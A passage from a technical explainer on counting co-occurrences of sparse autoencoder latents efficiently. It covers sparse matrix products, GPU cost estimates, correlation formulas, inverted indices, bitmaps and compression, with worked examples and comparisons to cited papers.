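Most sparse matrix libraries arrange the work differently. They use a method that Fred Gustavson published in *Two Fast Algorithms for Sparse Matrices* (1978), which completes one row of the result before moving on to the next. For co-occurrence counts, it looks like this:

```
for each latent i:
    row = m zeros
    for each token t on which i is active:
        for each latent j active on t:
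            row[j] = row[j] + 1
    write row to C[i, :]
```

In the example, latent A is active on tokens 1, 2 and 4. To fill the first row of the table, the program counts the latents in the lists of those tokens, {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {A, D}. This takes seven additions and gives 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 1 for D. Over all rows, the number of additions is again the sum of k² over the tokens, because the program reads a token's list of k active latents once for each latent in it.

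This keeps all the scattered additions within a single row. With 4-byte counts, a row for 131,072 latents takes 524 kilobytes, which fits in the cache of many processor cores, while the whole table takes 69 gigabytes. Rows are also independent, so different processes can work on different rows without conflict.

The disadvantages of Gustavson's method are in how it reads the data. The program returns to the same token k times, and the tokens it needs for one latent are scattered through the text. *SparseZipper* (2025) counts it as an advantage of Gustavson's method that both input matrices can have the same storage format, while the outer-product form needs one matrix sorted by column and the other by row. For BᵀB, the outer-product form has the storage advantage instead. Column t of Bᵀ is the same list as row t of B, so this per-token form needs only one copy of the data, sorted by token,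 while Gustavson's method also needs a copy sorted by latent.

A third arrangement would compute the cells one pair of latents at a time, each as the product of two columns. As *SparseZipper* explains, two very sparse columns often have no entries in common, so many of these products are zero. With 131,072 latents, the program would examine 8.6 billion pairs, including those that never occur together.

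### Where the partial sums go

Implementations of Gustavson's method differ mainly in the accumulator, the structure that holds a row while the program is adding to it. *MAGNUS* (2025), a version for ordinary processors, covers three kinds:

- A dense accumulator has a counter for every latent, as in the pseudocode above.
- A hash table has counters only for the latents that have appeared so far. It saves space in short rows, but every addition requires a lookup.
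- Expand-sort-compress writes out every product first, sorts the products by position, and then merges those that belong to the same cell.

Expand-sort-compress suits results in which few products share a cell. Gu, Moreira and colleagues (2020), in *Bandwidth-Optimized Parallel Algorithms for Sparse Matrix-Matrix Multiplication using Propagation Blocking*, sped up this approach for ordinary processors, but found that it can be slower than the alternatives when each nonzero cell receives more than about four products. Co-occurrence counts over a long text are well above that threshold. In the large case below, 180 billion additions go into at most 17 billion cells, an average of more than ten per cell. The unsorted list would also need about 1.4 terabytes, at 8 bytes for each pair of latent numbers.

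A dense accumulator is more suitable, but on a GPU a full row may be too large for the fast memory next to the processors. On Nvidia's H200, each group of processors has at most 228 kilobytes of this memory, less than half of what a row of 131,072 counters needs. *gMAGNUS* (Wolfson-Pou, Helal and Petrini, 2026) therefore splits the products of long rows into chunks by column, so that each chunk's counters fit. A row of 131,072 counters would need at least three chunks.

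### The cost is the sum of k²

Both forms of the algorithm perform the same number of additions:

cost = Σ_t k_t²

where k_t is the number of latents active on token t. The width of the SAE does not appear in the formula. If an SAE has twice as many latents but the same number active per token, the additions stay the same while the dense method's work quadruples.

The average L0 alone gives only a lower limit. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

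Σ_t k_t² = T × (L0² + variance of k) ≥ T × L0²

The two sides are equal only if every token has the same number of active latents, as with a TopK SAE. In the five-token example, L0 is 2 and the variance is 0.4, which gives 5 × (4 + 0.4) = 22. Using only the squared average gives 5 × 4 = 20.

The difference can be larger with other SAEs. The amount of computation is 25% above the lower limit if the standard deviation of k is half of L0, and twice the limit if the standard deviation equals L0. Since k is quick to compute, a short sample of the text is enough to estimate the true amount before a long run.

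Now take the SAE for Gemma 2 27B from the first section, with m = 131,072 and L0 = 134, and 10 million tokens:

- The sparse method needs at least 10,000,000 × 134² ≈ 1.8 × 10¹¹ additions.
- The dense method needs 10,000,000 × 131,072² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds.

The ratio is (131,072 / 134)², or about 957,000.

### How much time this saves

On a GPU, the dense method performs operations about 10,000 times faster than the sparse method, so a million-fold reduction in arithmetic gives a speedup much smaller than a million-fold.

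Dense multiplication is fast because it reuses each number many times. A GPU loads a block of each matrix into fast memory, and circuits called tensor cores multiply the blocks. An H100 peaks at nearly 500 trillion multiply-adds a second on 16-bit numbers, and 300 trillion is a realistic assumption for large matrices. That is 30 times the rate in the first section's table, which did not assume tensor cores, so the dense method takes about 9.5 minutes rather than 5 hours.

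The per-token form scatters its additions across a 69-gigabyte table. NVIDIA gives the H100's cache as 50 megabytes, less than a thousandth of that size, so the GPU can rarely reuse cached counts and nearly every addition has to go to main memory. The memory moves data in pieces of at least 32 bytes, so to change one 4-byte count, the GPU reads 32 bytes and later writes 32 bytes back. NVIDIA's *GH200 Superchip Benchmark Guide* lists a peak bandwidth of 3,352 gigabytes a second for the H100, which would allow at most 52 billion additions a second. At that rate, the whole count would take at least 3.4 seconds.

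Even that limit may be hard to reach. According to *Enabling full-speed random access to the entire memory on the A100 GPU* (2024), an A100 reaches full speed on random accesses only if each thread stays within a window of less than 64 gigabytes. The table is slightly too large for such a window, but half of it would fit.

Measurements of Gustavson's method give a similar figure. In *OCEAN*, Li and Guidi (2026) timed their GPU program on 64 rectangular sparse matrices, multiplying each by its own transpose, as in BᵀB. On an H100, the program averaged 60.7 billion operations per second. They count two operations for each pair of entries multiplied, so this is about 30 billion additions to the table per second.

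The next table applies these rates to the Gemma case. The last row uses the speed that Gu and colleagues report for earlier sparse methods on random matrices, up to 500 million products a second on one Intel Skylake processor.

| Method | Hardware | Operations per second | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | H100 | 300 trillion (assumed) | 9.5 minutes |
| Sparse | H100 | 30 billion | 6 seconds |
| Sparse | A100 | 18 billion | 10 seconds |
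| Sparse | One Intel processor | 0.5 billion | 6 minutes |

On the H100, the sparse method is therefore about 95 times as fast as the dense one. It also makes the task practical without a GPU, since an ordinary processor that sustained a trillion multiply-adds a second would need two days for the dense product.

These times are estimates, and the sparse ones could be off by a factor of several. None of the test matrices came from an SAE, and the times assume that every token has exactly 134 active latents. The dense method could also be faster. The entries of B are zeros and ones, so 8-bit arithmetic is exact and roughly twice as fast, and skipping half of the symmetric table could nearly halve the remaining time. Both changes would cut the dense time to about two and a half minutes, which is still many times slower than the sparse method.

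Speed also depends on the library, and published results for the most convenient one, Nvidia's cuSPARSE, differ widely. On an A100, Li and Guidi measured 3.4 billion operations a second for cuSPARSE and 63.7 billion for their own program, both on square matrices. At cuSPARSE's rate, the Gemma case would take nearly two minutes. On an H200, Wolfson-Pou and colleagues found cuSPARSE only 1.8 times slower than their own program. The results differ partly because the two groups treated failures and settings differently. cuSPARSE failed on 82 of Li and Guidi's 337 matrices, and they counted each failure as the slowest valid time of any program. Wolfson-Pou and colleagues used the fastest of seven cuSPARSE configurations. A short trial on real activations is more informative than either average.

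### When counting is not the slowest step

The comparison so far leaves out the steps before counting. Running Gemma 2 27B on 10 million tokens takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds, or 15 minutes at 300 trillion a second. The whole job therefore takes about 25 minutes with dense counting and a little over 15 with sparse counting. If the activations are already on disk, the sparse count finishes in seconds, a hundred times faster than the dense count.

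Converting the encoder's output to sparse form also takes time. It would take 40 seconds for 10 million tokens at the 4 microseconds per token estimated in the previous section for exact allocation. That is several times longer than the counting itself. Batches larger than the 32 tokens in that benchmark should reduce the conversion time considerably. Reading the encoder's output once at full bandwidth takes only about 1.6 seconds.

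### When dense batches still make sense

The two methods take equally long when k²/(sparse rate) equals m²/(dense rate). The break-even density is therefore

k / m = √(sparse rate / dense rate) = √(30 billion / 300 trillion) = 1%

On these assumptions, the sparse method is faster below a density of 1%, and the dense method is faster above it. Because the break-even density scales with the square root of the sparse rate, a sparse rate four times lower would only halve it, to 0.5%.

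Here are the estimated H100 times for some of the SAEs in the earlier sections, again with 10 million tokens:

| SAE | Latents | Active per token | Density | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, narrow | 16,384 | 160 | 0.98% | 9 s | 9 s |
| GPT-2 small, last layer | 24,576 | 59 | 0.24% | 20 s | 1 s |
| Qwen3, wide | 65,536 | 160 | 0.24% | 2.4 min | 9 s |
| Gemma 2 27B | 131,072 | 134 | 0.10% | 9.5 min | 6 s |

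For the narrow Qwen3 SAE, the two methods are about equally fast. For GPT-2 small, the sparse method is many times faster, but a researcher who needs the table only once may prefer dense multiplication, which takes 20 seconds and a single line of code. Dense multiplication is also a sensible choice for a selected group of latents. With 4,096 latents, it takes less than a second for 10 million tokens.

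In a dense batch, sixteen-bit numbers can represent the zeros and ones exactly, but not every large count. Whole numbers are exact only up to 256 in bfloat16 and up to 2,048 in float16. Some software returns the result in the same format as the inputs, so with bfloat16 inputs, the count for a latent active on 1,001 tokens of a batch may come out as 1,000. The program should request a 32-bit result.

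The batches should also be large, because after each one the GPU adds a full table of new counts to the running totals. For 131,072 latents, this reads and writes at least 137 gigabytes, which takes about 41 milliseconds. Multiplying a batch of 4,096 tokens takes 235 milliseconds, so the overhead is acceptable. With fewer than roughly 700 tokens per batch, updating the totals takes longer than the multiplication.

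### Strengths instead of counts

To account for activation strengths, the program adds the product of the two latents' strengths instead of 1, which gives XᵀX instead of BᵀB. A token on which latent A has strength 2 and latent B has strength 0.5 adds 4 to cell AA, 1 to AB and to BA, and 0.25 to BB. Each token still requires k² updates. The total can be checked in a similar way, because each token must add the square of its summed strengths, here 2.5² = 6.25.

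*From Flat to Hierarchical* uses this table to measure how varied the combinations of active latents are. The measure, called effective rank, is computed from the table's eigenvalues and is higher when latents co-activate in many different patterns. In tests on vision models, the effective rank of standard SAEs soon levelled off as more latents were allowed to be active at once. It kept growing for the paper's own SAE, which selects latents one after another.

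### Correlation without losing the zeros

Pearson correlation measures whether two latents rise above their own averages together. The textbook procedure first centres the data by subtracting each latent's average strength from all of its entries. This is a mistake for sparse data because a latent that is inactive on a token would get a small negative number instead of zero, and nearly all of the 1.3 trillion entries in the Gemma case would become nonzero.

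The formula in the first section avoids this, because it works from raw sums and subtracts the averages only at the end. If s_ij is a cell of XᵀX and μ_i is latent i's average strength over all T tokens, including those where it is inactive, then the covariance is

cov_ij = s_ij / T − μ_i μ_j

Dividing the covariance by the product of the two latents' standard deviations gives their correlation. Besides XᵀX, this needs only one running sum per latent. The result is the same as with centred data, apart from rounding.

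The formula also works for binary activations, with the table of counts in place of XᵀX. In the five-token example, latents A and B are each active on three-fifths of the tokens and together on two-fifths. Their covariance is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.04 and each has a variance of 0.24, so their correlation is 0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 0.17. C is also active on three-fifths of the tokens but shares only one with A, so the correlation between A and C is about −0.67.

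Two latents that never occur together have a slightly negative correlation. If each is active on 0.1% of tokens, the correlation is about −0.001. A program doesn't need to store these values because it can compute them from the averages when needed. Balcells and colleagues left such pairs without a value.

They also considered an uncentred correlation, which doesn't subtract the product of the means, μ_i μ_j. This makes almost no difference for rare latents. The omitted term, divided by the product of the latents' root-mean-square strengths, is at most √(p_i p_j), where p is a latent's density. That is 0.001 when both densities are 0.1%. The difference becomes serious for latents that are often active. Two latents that each have a constant strength on 30% of tokens, but never on the same ones, have an uncentred value of 0 and a true correlation of −0.43.

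### Latents from two layers

The co-occurrence table for latents from two layers is B₁ᵀB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the layers' binary matrices. If token t has k_t active latents in the first layer and l_t in the second, it adds 1 to k_t l_t cells, so the product takes Σ_t k_t l_t additions. Both matrices must list the same tokens in the same order.

In the last two layers of GPT-2 small, an average of 54 and 59 latents are active per token. If these numbers vary little between tokens, the sparse method needs about 54 × 59 × 10,000,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁰ additions for ten million tokens, while the dense method needs 6.0 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds. At the H100 rates above, the sparse method takes one second and the dense method takes 20. No pair of adjacent layers has a product much higher than 71 × 71, so the sparse counts for all 11 pairs that Balcells and colleagues studied would take less than 20 seconds.

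This table isn't symmetric, so the program can't skip half of it. Its diagonal has no special meaning, since latent 5 in one layer doesn't correspond to latent 5 in the next. The program must therefore count each latent's frequency separately to compute Jaccard similarity or lift. The check on the total still works, with Σ k_t l_t in place of Σ k_t².

### Adding up partial tables

Adding up batches, as in the first section, also works across machines. *Direct QR factorizations for tall-and-skinny matrices in MapReduce architectures* (Benson, Gleich and Demmel, 2013) computes AᵀA this way on a cluster. Each machine computes a table from its share of the rows of A, and a second step adds the tables cell by cell.

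In the five-token example, one machine could process tokens 1 to 3 and another tokens 4 and 5. The first would count A and B together twice and the second zero times, for a total of 2. Each machine would count B and C together once, also for a total of 2.

Machines can send far less data if each one adds up its own products first. Bosagh Zadeh and Carlsson consider a matrix with 10¹³ rows, 10,000 columns and up to 20 nonzero entries per row. Sending every product across the network would take up to 4 × 10¹⁵ messages, which they call infeasible, and they propose random sampling to reduce the number. If each of 1,000 machines first added up its own products, it would send at most 100 million cells, or 10¹¹ for the whole cluster.

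The tables for a wide SAE are large, so machines should exchange them rarely. Sending a 69-gigabyte table over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second takes 1.4 seconds. If seven machines send their tables to an eighth one after another, that takes about 10 seconds, which is longer than a single H100 needs to count all 10 million tokens. Splitting the work across machines is worthwhile for much longer texts, or when the machines are already running the language model together.

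On a single machine, sparse batches don't need separate tables. In the Gemma case, a batch of 4,096 tokens requires about 74 million additions, which change at most 0.4% of the table's cells. Making them directly in the running table takes about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 41 milliseconds to add a full table of mostly zeros.

Whole-number counts add up exactly in any order, and four-byte unsigned integers can hold them for texts of up to 4.3 billion tokens. A four-byte floating-point count stops increasing at 16,777,216 when a program adds 1 at a time. In a text of a billion tokens, any latent active on more than 1.7% of them would reach that limit. Sums of strengths need floating-point numbers, so the order of addition can change their last digits.

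Similarity measures can't be combined in the same way, so the program must add the counts before computing similarities. For latents B and C, the Jaccard similarity is 1/3 on the first three tokens and 1 on the last two. The average is 0.67, but the correct value for the whole text is 2 / (3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5.

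## When is it better to look up the tokens of each latent in an inverted index?

An inverted index is better when a researcher is interested in only a few latents. It lists the tokens on which each latent is active, so a program can find the latents that co-occur with a given one in milliseconds, without building a table of 17 billion cells. The index can also retrieve the passages that contributed to a count, count how often three latents are active together, and limit a count to part of the text, none of which is possible with a table of pair counts. The sparse matrix product is still faster for computing the complete table.

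### Posting lists and how to build them

Search engines use inverted indices to find the documents that contain a given word. In the terminology of Pibiri and Venturini (2019), in *Techniques for Inverted Index Compression*, each word has a posting list, a sorted sequence of the documents in which it appears. With an SAE, latents take the place of words and tokens take the place of documents. The five-token example from the previous section, with active latents {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {C}, {A, D} and {B, C}, has these posting lists:

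| Latent | Posting list |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 2, 3, 5 |
| D | 4 |

The lists hold the same ten entries as storage by token, but with rows and columns swapped, so the index is Bᵀ in CSR form. A counting sort builds the index with the same steps that built CSR earlier, applied to latents instead of tokens. The program counts how often each latent occurs (3, 3, 3 and 1) and adds up the counts to find where each list begins (0, 3, 6 and 9). It then reads the entries again in token order and writes each token's number into the next free place in the list of every latent active on that token.

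Token 1 goes to places 0 and 3, token 2 to places 1, 4 and 6, and so on. The finished array is 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 5, 2, 3, 5, 4. The program reads the tokens in order, so every list is sorted without any comparisons. The work is proportional to the number of nonzero activations plus the number of latents, since each latent needs a counter.

In the Gemma 2 27B case, 10 million tokens with 134 active latents each produce 1.34 billion index entries, which take 5.4 GB at 4 bytes each. Divided among 131,072 latents, that is an average of about 10,200 tokens per list, but the lengths vary widely. In a Gemma 2 9B SAE of the same width, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% of latents were active at most 200 times in 10 million tokens.

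### Counting one pair

The co-occurrence count of two latents is the number of tokens their posting lists share. The simplest way to find it is a merge, which starts at the beginning of both lists and compares the two current tokens. If they match, it adds 1 to the count and advances in both lists. Otherwise, it advances in the list with the smaller token number. For A and B, it finds matches at tokens 1 and 2, moves past 4, and stops with a count of 2. Merging lists with n_i and n_j entries takes at most n_i + n_j steps.

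When one list is much shorter than the other, it's faster to look up each of its entries in the longer list by binary search, which halves the remaining range with every comparison. This takes about n_i × log₂ n_j comparisons, where n_i and n_j are the lengths of the shorter and longer lists. A variant called galloping search starts from the last position found, looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead until it reaches or passes the entry, and then does a binary search within the last jump. *Better bitmap performance with Roaring bitmaps* (Chambi, Lemire and colleagues, 2014) uses a merge if the lengths differ by less than a factor of 64 and galloping search otherwise.

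The third option is a bitmap, which has one bit per token, set to 1 where the latent is active. A processor can combine two latents' bitmaps 64 tokens at a time with a single AND instruction, then count the 1s in the result with a second instruction. For T tokens, this takes T/64 steps, regardless of how many tokens the latents are active on. A program can also combine a list with a bitmap by checking one bit for each entry in the list.

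Suppose that a rare latent is active on 200 of 10 million tokens and a common one on 500,000 (5%). The table gives the approximate number of steps for each method:

| Method | Two rare latents | Rare and common | Two common latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 400 | 500,200 | 1,000,000 |
| Binary search | 1,600 | 3,800 | 9,500,000 |
| List against bitmap | 200 | 200 | 500,000 |
| Two bitmaps | 156,250 | 156,250 | 156,250 |

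Merging token lists works well for two rare latents. Comparing bitmaps takes fewer steps than merging once the latents' densities add up to more than 1/64, or about 1.6%, so it suits two common latents. When one latent is rare and the other is common, checking the rare latent's 200 tokens in the common latent's bitmap takes the fewest steps. If there is no bitmap, binary search is a good substitute.

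It makes sense to create bitmaps only for the common latents, because bitmaps for every latent would take up too much space. Each bitmap takes 1.25 MB for 10 million tokens, so 131,072 of them would take 164 GB, compared with 5.4 GB for the lists.

Roaring bitmaps, which Chambi and colleagues introduced, divide the token positions into stretches of 65,536. They store a stretch with up to 4,096 active positions as a sorted list of 2-byte numbers, and a fuller one as a bitmap. A latent that responds to program code could therefore have bitmaps for stretches of source code and short lists elsewhere. The format also stores the number of entries in each stretch, so a latent's own frequency is quick to compute.

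But most SAE latents are too rare to benefit much. Chambi and colleagues assume a density above 0.1%, because below that the overhead of each stretch becomes significant. The average latent in the Gemma case is right at this limit. A latent with 200 activations would have only one or two per stretch, so a plain list would suit it better.

### Finding all partners of one latent

A more common task is to find every latent that co-occurs with a given one. This takes a single round of Gustavson's method and requires both the inverted index and the original storage by token. The program reads each token in the latent's posting list and counts how many of those tokens each latent is active on. For latent C, it reads tokens 2, 3 and 5 and gets 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 0 for D, which is row C of the table of counts.

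Counting one latent's co-occurrences from the index takes one addition for each active latent on each listed token, or about n_i × L0 in total. An average latent in the Gemma case needs 10,200 × 134 ≈ 1.4 million additions. At the 500 million additions a second assumed earlier for an ordinary processor, this takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6 minutes for the whole table. A latent active on 200 tokens needs about 27,000 additions.

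The formula is somewhat too low on average, because a token with many active latents appears in many posting lists. Averaged over all index entries, a listed token has Σk² / Σk active latents. In the five-token example, this is 22/10 = 2.2, compared with an L0 of 2. The excess over L0 grows with the variance of k, as it does for the full product.

The program needs memory for only one row of counters, and both copies of the activations can stay on disk. With a drive that handles 500,000 random reads a second, fetching the tokens of an average latent would take about 20 milliseconds. This is longer than the counting takes but still fast enough for interactive use.

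### Why intersecting every pair is wasteful

Filling the whole table by intersecting the posting lists of every pair takes far more work than the sparse matrix product. Each list takes part in m − 1 merges, so the total is about (m − 1) × T × L0 steps, while the product needs about T × L0² additions. The ratio is roughly m / L0, or nearly 1,000 in the Gemma case.

Billerbeck, Zobel and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Methods for Calculating Term Co-Occurrence Frequencies*, measured the difference on web pages. They counted the documents in which each pair of words occurs, using a single thread on a server with 64 GB of memory. The methods included these:

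- LIST-PAIRS intersects the posting lists of every pair. It needed more than an hour for just over 30,000 documents, and its running time grew faster than the collection.
- LIST-SCAN walks through each word's posting list and tallies the words of each document, like the query above. It processed about 100,000 documents in half an hour, and its running time grew almost in proportion to the collection.
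- NAÏVE goes through the documents in order and keeps a dictionary of all pairs found so far. It took almost two hours and more than 200 GB of memory for 10,000 documents.

LIST-SCAN finished the full collection of 1.69 million documents in just over 20 hours and counted 74 billion distinct pairs. LIST-BLOCKS, a related method that processes posting lists in groups, took nearly the same time. Both were clearly faster in the measurements than LIST-PAIRS, although the paper's abstract credits LIST-PAIRS with the high speed.

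NAÏVE did poorly because the web pages contain 5.75 million distinct words. A full table of pairs would have 33 trillion cells, so the program had to use a dictionary and write parts of it to disk. The per-token algorithm of the previous section avoids this problem because the table for 131,072 latents has 17 billion cells and can fit in the memory of a single GPU, where each addition goes directly to its cell. LIST-PAIRS would still be slow with latents because of the number of intersections it computes.

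### What a table of counts leaves out

The table shows that A and B occur together twice, and the posting lists add that this happens on tokens 1 and 2, so a researcher can read the text around those tokens. The text can help explain a high count, which may reflect a shared meaning, a common phrase, or one document repeated many times in the data. Paulo and colleagues give a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens each and have it explain a single latent. Intersecting two posting lists could supply the same kind of passages for a pair. This requires complete lists, and some stores keep only each latent's strongest examples.

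Pair counts also don't determine how often three latents occur together. Take two short texts:

- In the first, the active latents on four tokens are {A, B, C}, {A}, {B} and {C}.
- In the second, the active latents on three tokens are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}.

In both texts, every latent is active twice and every pair occurs together once, so their tables of counts are identical. But all three latents occur together once in the first text and never in the second. A table of all triples is impractical, because 131,072 latents form about 375 trillion triples. With an index, the program intersects the lists of A and B, then intersects the result with the list of C. It should start with the two shortest lists, because the result can never be longer than the shortest list used so far.

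The program can find every latent that co-occurs with a given pair by counting the active latents on the tokens where both members of the pair are active. If latents A and B are both active on 50 tokens, and each of those tokens has 134 active latents, about 6,700 additions give the counts of all triples that contain A and B.

An index can also be used to count co-occurrences within selected documents, such as those in French or from one website. The table combines counts from all documents, so each new selection requires a new table. With an index, the program keeps only the posting-list entries that fall within the chosen documents. If documents are stored one after another, each is a range of token numbers, and binary search finds where that range begins in a list. For a scattered selection, the program can intersect a bitmap of the chosen tokens with the latents' bitmaps, as if it belonged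 to another latent.

*Real-Time Construction Algorithm of Co-Occurrence Network Based on Inverted Index* (2023) uses this kind of restriction to build networks of related words. The algorithm retrieves the most frequent words in the documents that pass a filter. It then adds each of these words to the filter in turn, retrieves the most frequent words again, and links them to the added word, repeating until it reaches a chosen depth. The same procedure could map the latents around one starting latent without counting pairs outside that neighbourhood.

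### The vertical layout in itemset mining

Data-mining researchers worked out much of this for shopping data while studying frequent-itemset mining, the search for sets of products that customers often buy together. Each transaction corresponds to a token, and each product to a latent. The "support" of a set is the number of transactions that contain every product in it, which corresponds to a co-occurrence count. The vertical layout stores a list of transactions for each product, while the horizontal layout stores a list of products for each transaction.

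Zaki's *Scalable Algorithms for Association Mining* (2000) is the main source for the vertical approach. Earlier programs had used parts of it. DLG, for example, kept a bit vector for each product and combined the vectors with AND. Zaki showed that intersecting lists is enough to find the support of a set of any size. His best-known algorithm, Eclat, builds larger sets from smaller ones that begin with the same item. In the five-token example, AB has the list {1, 2} and AC has {2}, so intersecting them gives {2} for ABC. If a set falls below the required support, Eclat drops it and every set that would contain it, because adding an item can't raise the support. Eclat can process each group of sets with the same first item separately in memory. The best of Zaki's algorithms were more than ten times as fast as earlier methods on his test data.

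Even so, Zaki used intersections only for triples and larger sets, after pair counts had ruled out most candidates. He calculated that intersecting all pairs of N items would mean reading the data about N/2 times, which for 131,072 latents is some 65,000 times. To count pairs, his programs instead converted the vertical layout back to the horizontal one, a block at a time, and updated a triangular table of counts directly. He found that the conversion added very little overhead. Counting pairs directly and using intersections only for larger sets would suit SAE latents too.

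But the intermediate lists can become too large for memory, which Zaki and Gouda, in *Fast Vertical Mining Using Diffsets*, call the main problem with vertical methods. The number of items can also be an obstacle, because an SAE has tens of thousands of latents. Bodwin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) note in *Latent Association Mining in Binary Data* that most itemset methods can handle very many transactions but only hundreds of items or fewer.

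A minimum support also favours common items. Bodwin and colleagues ran Eclat on 9,835 grocery transactions with 169 products and a minimum support of 5%. All three sets it found contained whole milk, the most common product. With SAE latents, the same cutoff would exclude nearly everything, because an average latent in the Gemma case is active on 0.1% of tokens. A much lower cutoff would admit more pairs, but those with the most common latents would still rank highest unless researchers sorted the pairs by a measure such as lift.

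### SAE latents in search engines

In 2026, several groups used inverted indices of SAE latents to find documents. Their systems treat the latents as a vocabulary, so a query can match a document that expresses the same idea in different words.

*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a TopK SAE on the token vectors of an existing search model, without changing the model. The SAE has 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token. To index a document, the method sums each latent's activations over all tokens and takes the square root. It ranks documents with BM25, a classic word-search formula that gives more weight to rare terms and adjusts for document length.

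This worked about as well as the models' usual way of comparing vectors, and sometimes better. The table shows average ranking quality on BEIR, a collection of 15 search datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Search model | Usual method | Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. Latent Terms had its largest advantage on LIMIT, a test designed to expose the weaknesses of systems that use a single vector per document. There, Latent Terms found 51% of the relevant documents in its top 20 results, while Contriever's usual method found 2.7%.

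Clavié and colleagues also found that latent frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common item appears about 1/r times as often as the most common one, except that an unusually large number of latents occur in a very large share of documents. Removing the most common 1% of latents (327 of them) lowered ranking quality by only 1% on one large dataset, while removing the most common 10% lowered it by 8%. With this distribution, a few posting lists are extremely long and most are short, so a program that counts co-occurrences will often have to intersect lists of very different lengths.

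Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a larger system called SPLARE. It uses an existing SAE with about 131,000 latents for Llama-3.1-8B. They keep the SAE fixed and fine-tune the language model for search, with a penalty that encourages fewer active latents. Without that penalty, a text can activate a few thousand latents in total. SPLARE takes each latent's strongest activation in the text and keeps at most 40 latents per query and 400 per document. On a multilingual benchmark it scored 62.3, against 61.7 for a comparable system that used the model's own vocabulary. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) takes a similar approach.

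SPLARE searched 8.8 million documents in about 5 milliseconds per query on a single thread, not counting the time to run the language model. With up to 400 latents per document, the index has at most 3.5 billion entries, or about 27,000 per latent on average. So inverted indices of SAE latents are practical at a larger scale than in the Gemma case, and existing search software can handle them.

But neither project reports pair counts, and we can't use the 5 milliseconds to estimate counting time, because a search only has to find the best-matching documents. Seismic, the software SPLARE uses, is designed for approximate search and can skip unpromising documents, while an exact count must visit every entry. Finding all partners of an average latent in SPLARE's index would take up to 27,000 × 400 ≈ 11 million additions, or about 20 milliseconds at the rate used above.

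The counts would also have a different meaning, because both systems store one entry per document. An intersection gives the number of documents in which two latents appear, even if they are active on distant tokens. In SPLARE, latents outside a document's top 400 would count as absent. When Formal and colleagues reduced the limit to 100, search quality fell by only 2%, but that limit would cut the number of pairs in a document with 400 latents from 79,800 to 4,950, a loss of about 94%. Fine-tuning also changes the activations, so SPLARE's counts would describe the search model rather than the original Llama.

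### Compressing the lists

Posting lists compress well because they are sorted. *On the Reproducibility of Experiments of Indexing Repetitive Document Collections* (2019) explains that traditional methods store the gaps between consecutive numbers in a code that uses fewer bits for small values. Latent B's list of 1, 2, 5 becomes 1, 1, 3.

The average gap is T / n_i, which is about 980 tokens for an average latent in the Gemma case. Variable-Byte, a simple code, uses seven bits of each byte for the number and one to mark whether another byte follows. Gaps below 128 take one byte and larger gaps below 16,384 take two, so the index shrinks from 5.4 GB to about 2.7 GB. If such a latent's activations were scattered at random, no code could average less than about 11.4 bits per entry, or 1.9 GB in total. Real activations are often clustered, which allows further savings. Pibiri and Venturini describe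 a method that stores each frequent pattern of gaps, such as 1, 1, 2, 1, as a single code and has special codes for long runs of consecutive numbers.

Decompression takes little time. *SIMD Compression and the Intersection of Sorted Integers* (Lemire, Boytsov and Kurz, 2014) reports decompression in as little as 0.7 processor cycles per number, using instructions that handle several numbers at once. At that rate, a 3 GHz processor would decompress a list of 10,200 tokens in about 2.4 microseconds. Pibiri and Venturini point out that compression can even speed up queries, because more of the index fits in fast memory.

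Binary search no longer works directly on the gaps, since each token number depends on all the gaps before it. A common solution is to store full token numbers at intervals, so a program can jump close to its target and decode only a short stretch of gaps.

### Adding new text

New tokens have higher numbers than existing ones, so their entries go at the ends of the lists. But the lists are stored back to back in one array with no spare space between them, so adding even one token means moving nearly all the entries. The usual approach is to collect new entries in a small index in memory and merge it with the large one from time to time.

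Frequent merging writes a lot of data, because each merge rewrites the whole index. If the tokens arrive in ten equal batches, the merges write 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 batches' worth of data, or 5.5 times the final index. With 1,000 batches, they write about 500 times the final index. *Efficiency & Scalability*, a set of lecture slides on search engines, describes geometric merging, which keeps several indices of increasing size and merges only those of similar size. If each index is twice as large as the last, merging 1,000 batches writes each entry about ten times, instead of an average of 500 times.

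Because co-occurrence counts can be added across batches, it is even simpler to keep each batch's index permanently, query all of them, and add up the results. This works well with tens of batches, but with thousands the program would spend much of its time looking up very short lists.

Small corrections to a Roaring bitmap are quick, because inserting or deleting a token changes only one chunk of the bitmap, which takes up at most about 8 kilobytes. To remove whole documents, a program can leave the lists unchanged and use a bitmap to exclude the documents' tokens at query time. A newly trained SAE, however, needs a new index, because its latent 12 has no connection to the old latent 12.

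## What do frequently active latents and long text windows do to the cost?

Frequently active latents and long text windows both increase the compute needed for a sparse count. Dense latents, those active on more than 10% of tokens, co-occur with other latents so often that a few dozen of them can account for a third of all additions. Counting over windows of text, such as sentences or documents, can put thousands of active latents into a single row, and ordinary dense multiplication may then be faster than a sparse product. Both problems can be fixed while keeping the counts exact, so compute is seldom a good reason to leave dense latents out. The evidence is mixed on how informative their counts are.

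### A few latents take a large share of the work

Li and colleagues counted with an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has about 16,000 latents and an average L0 of 41. A token with 41 active latents adds to 41² = 1,681 cells. Suppose that 8 of the 41 are dense. The other 33 account for 33² = 1,089 cells among themselves, so the remaining 592 cells, or 35%, involve at least one dense latent. In general, if d of a token's k active latents are dense, their share of the work is

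1 − (1 − d/k)²

which is almost twice their share of the activations when d is small.

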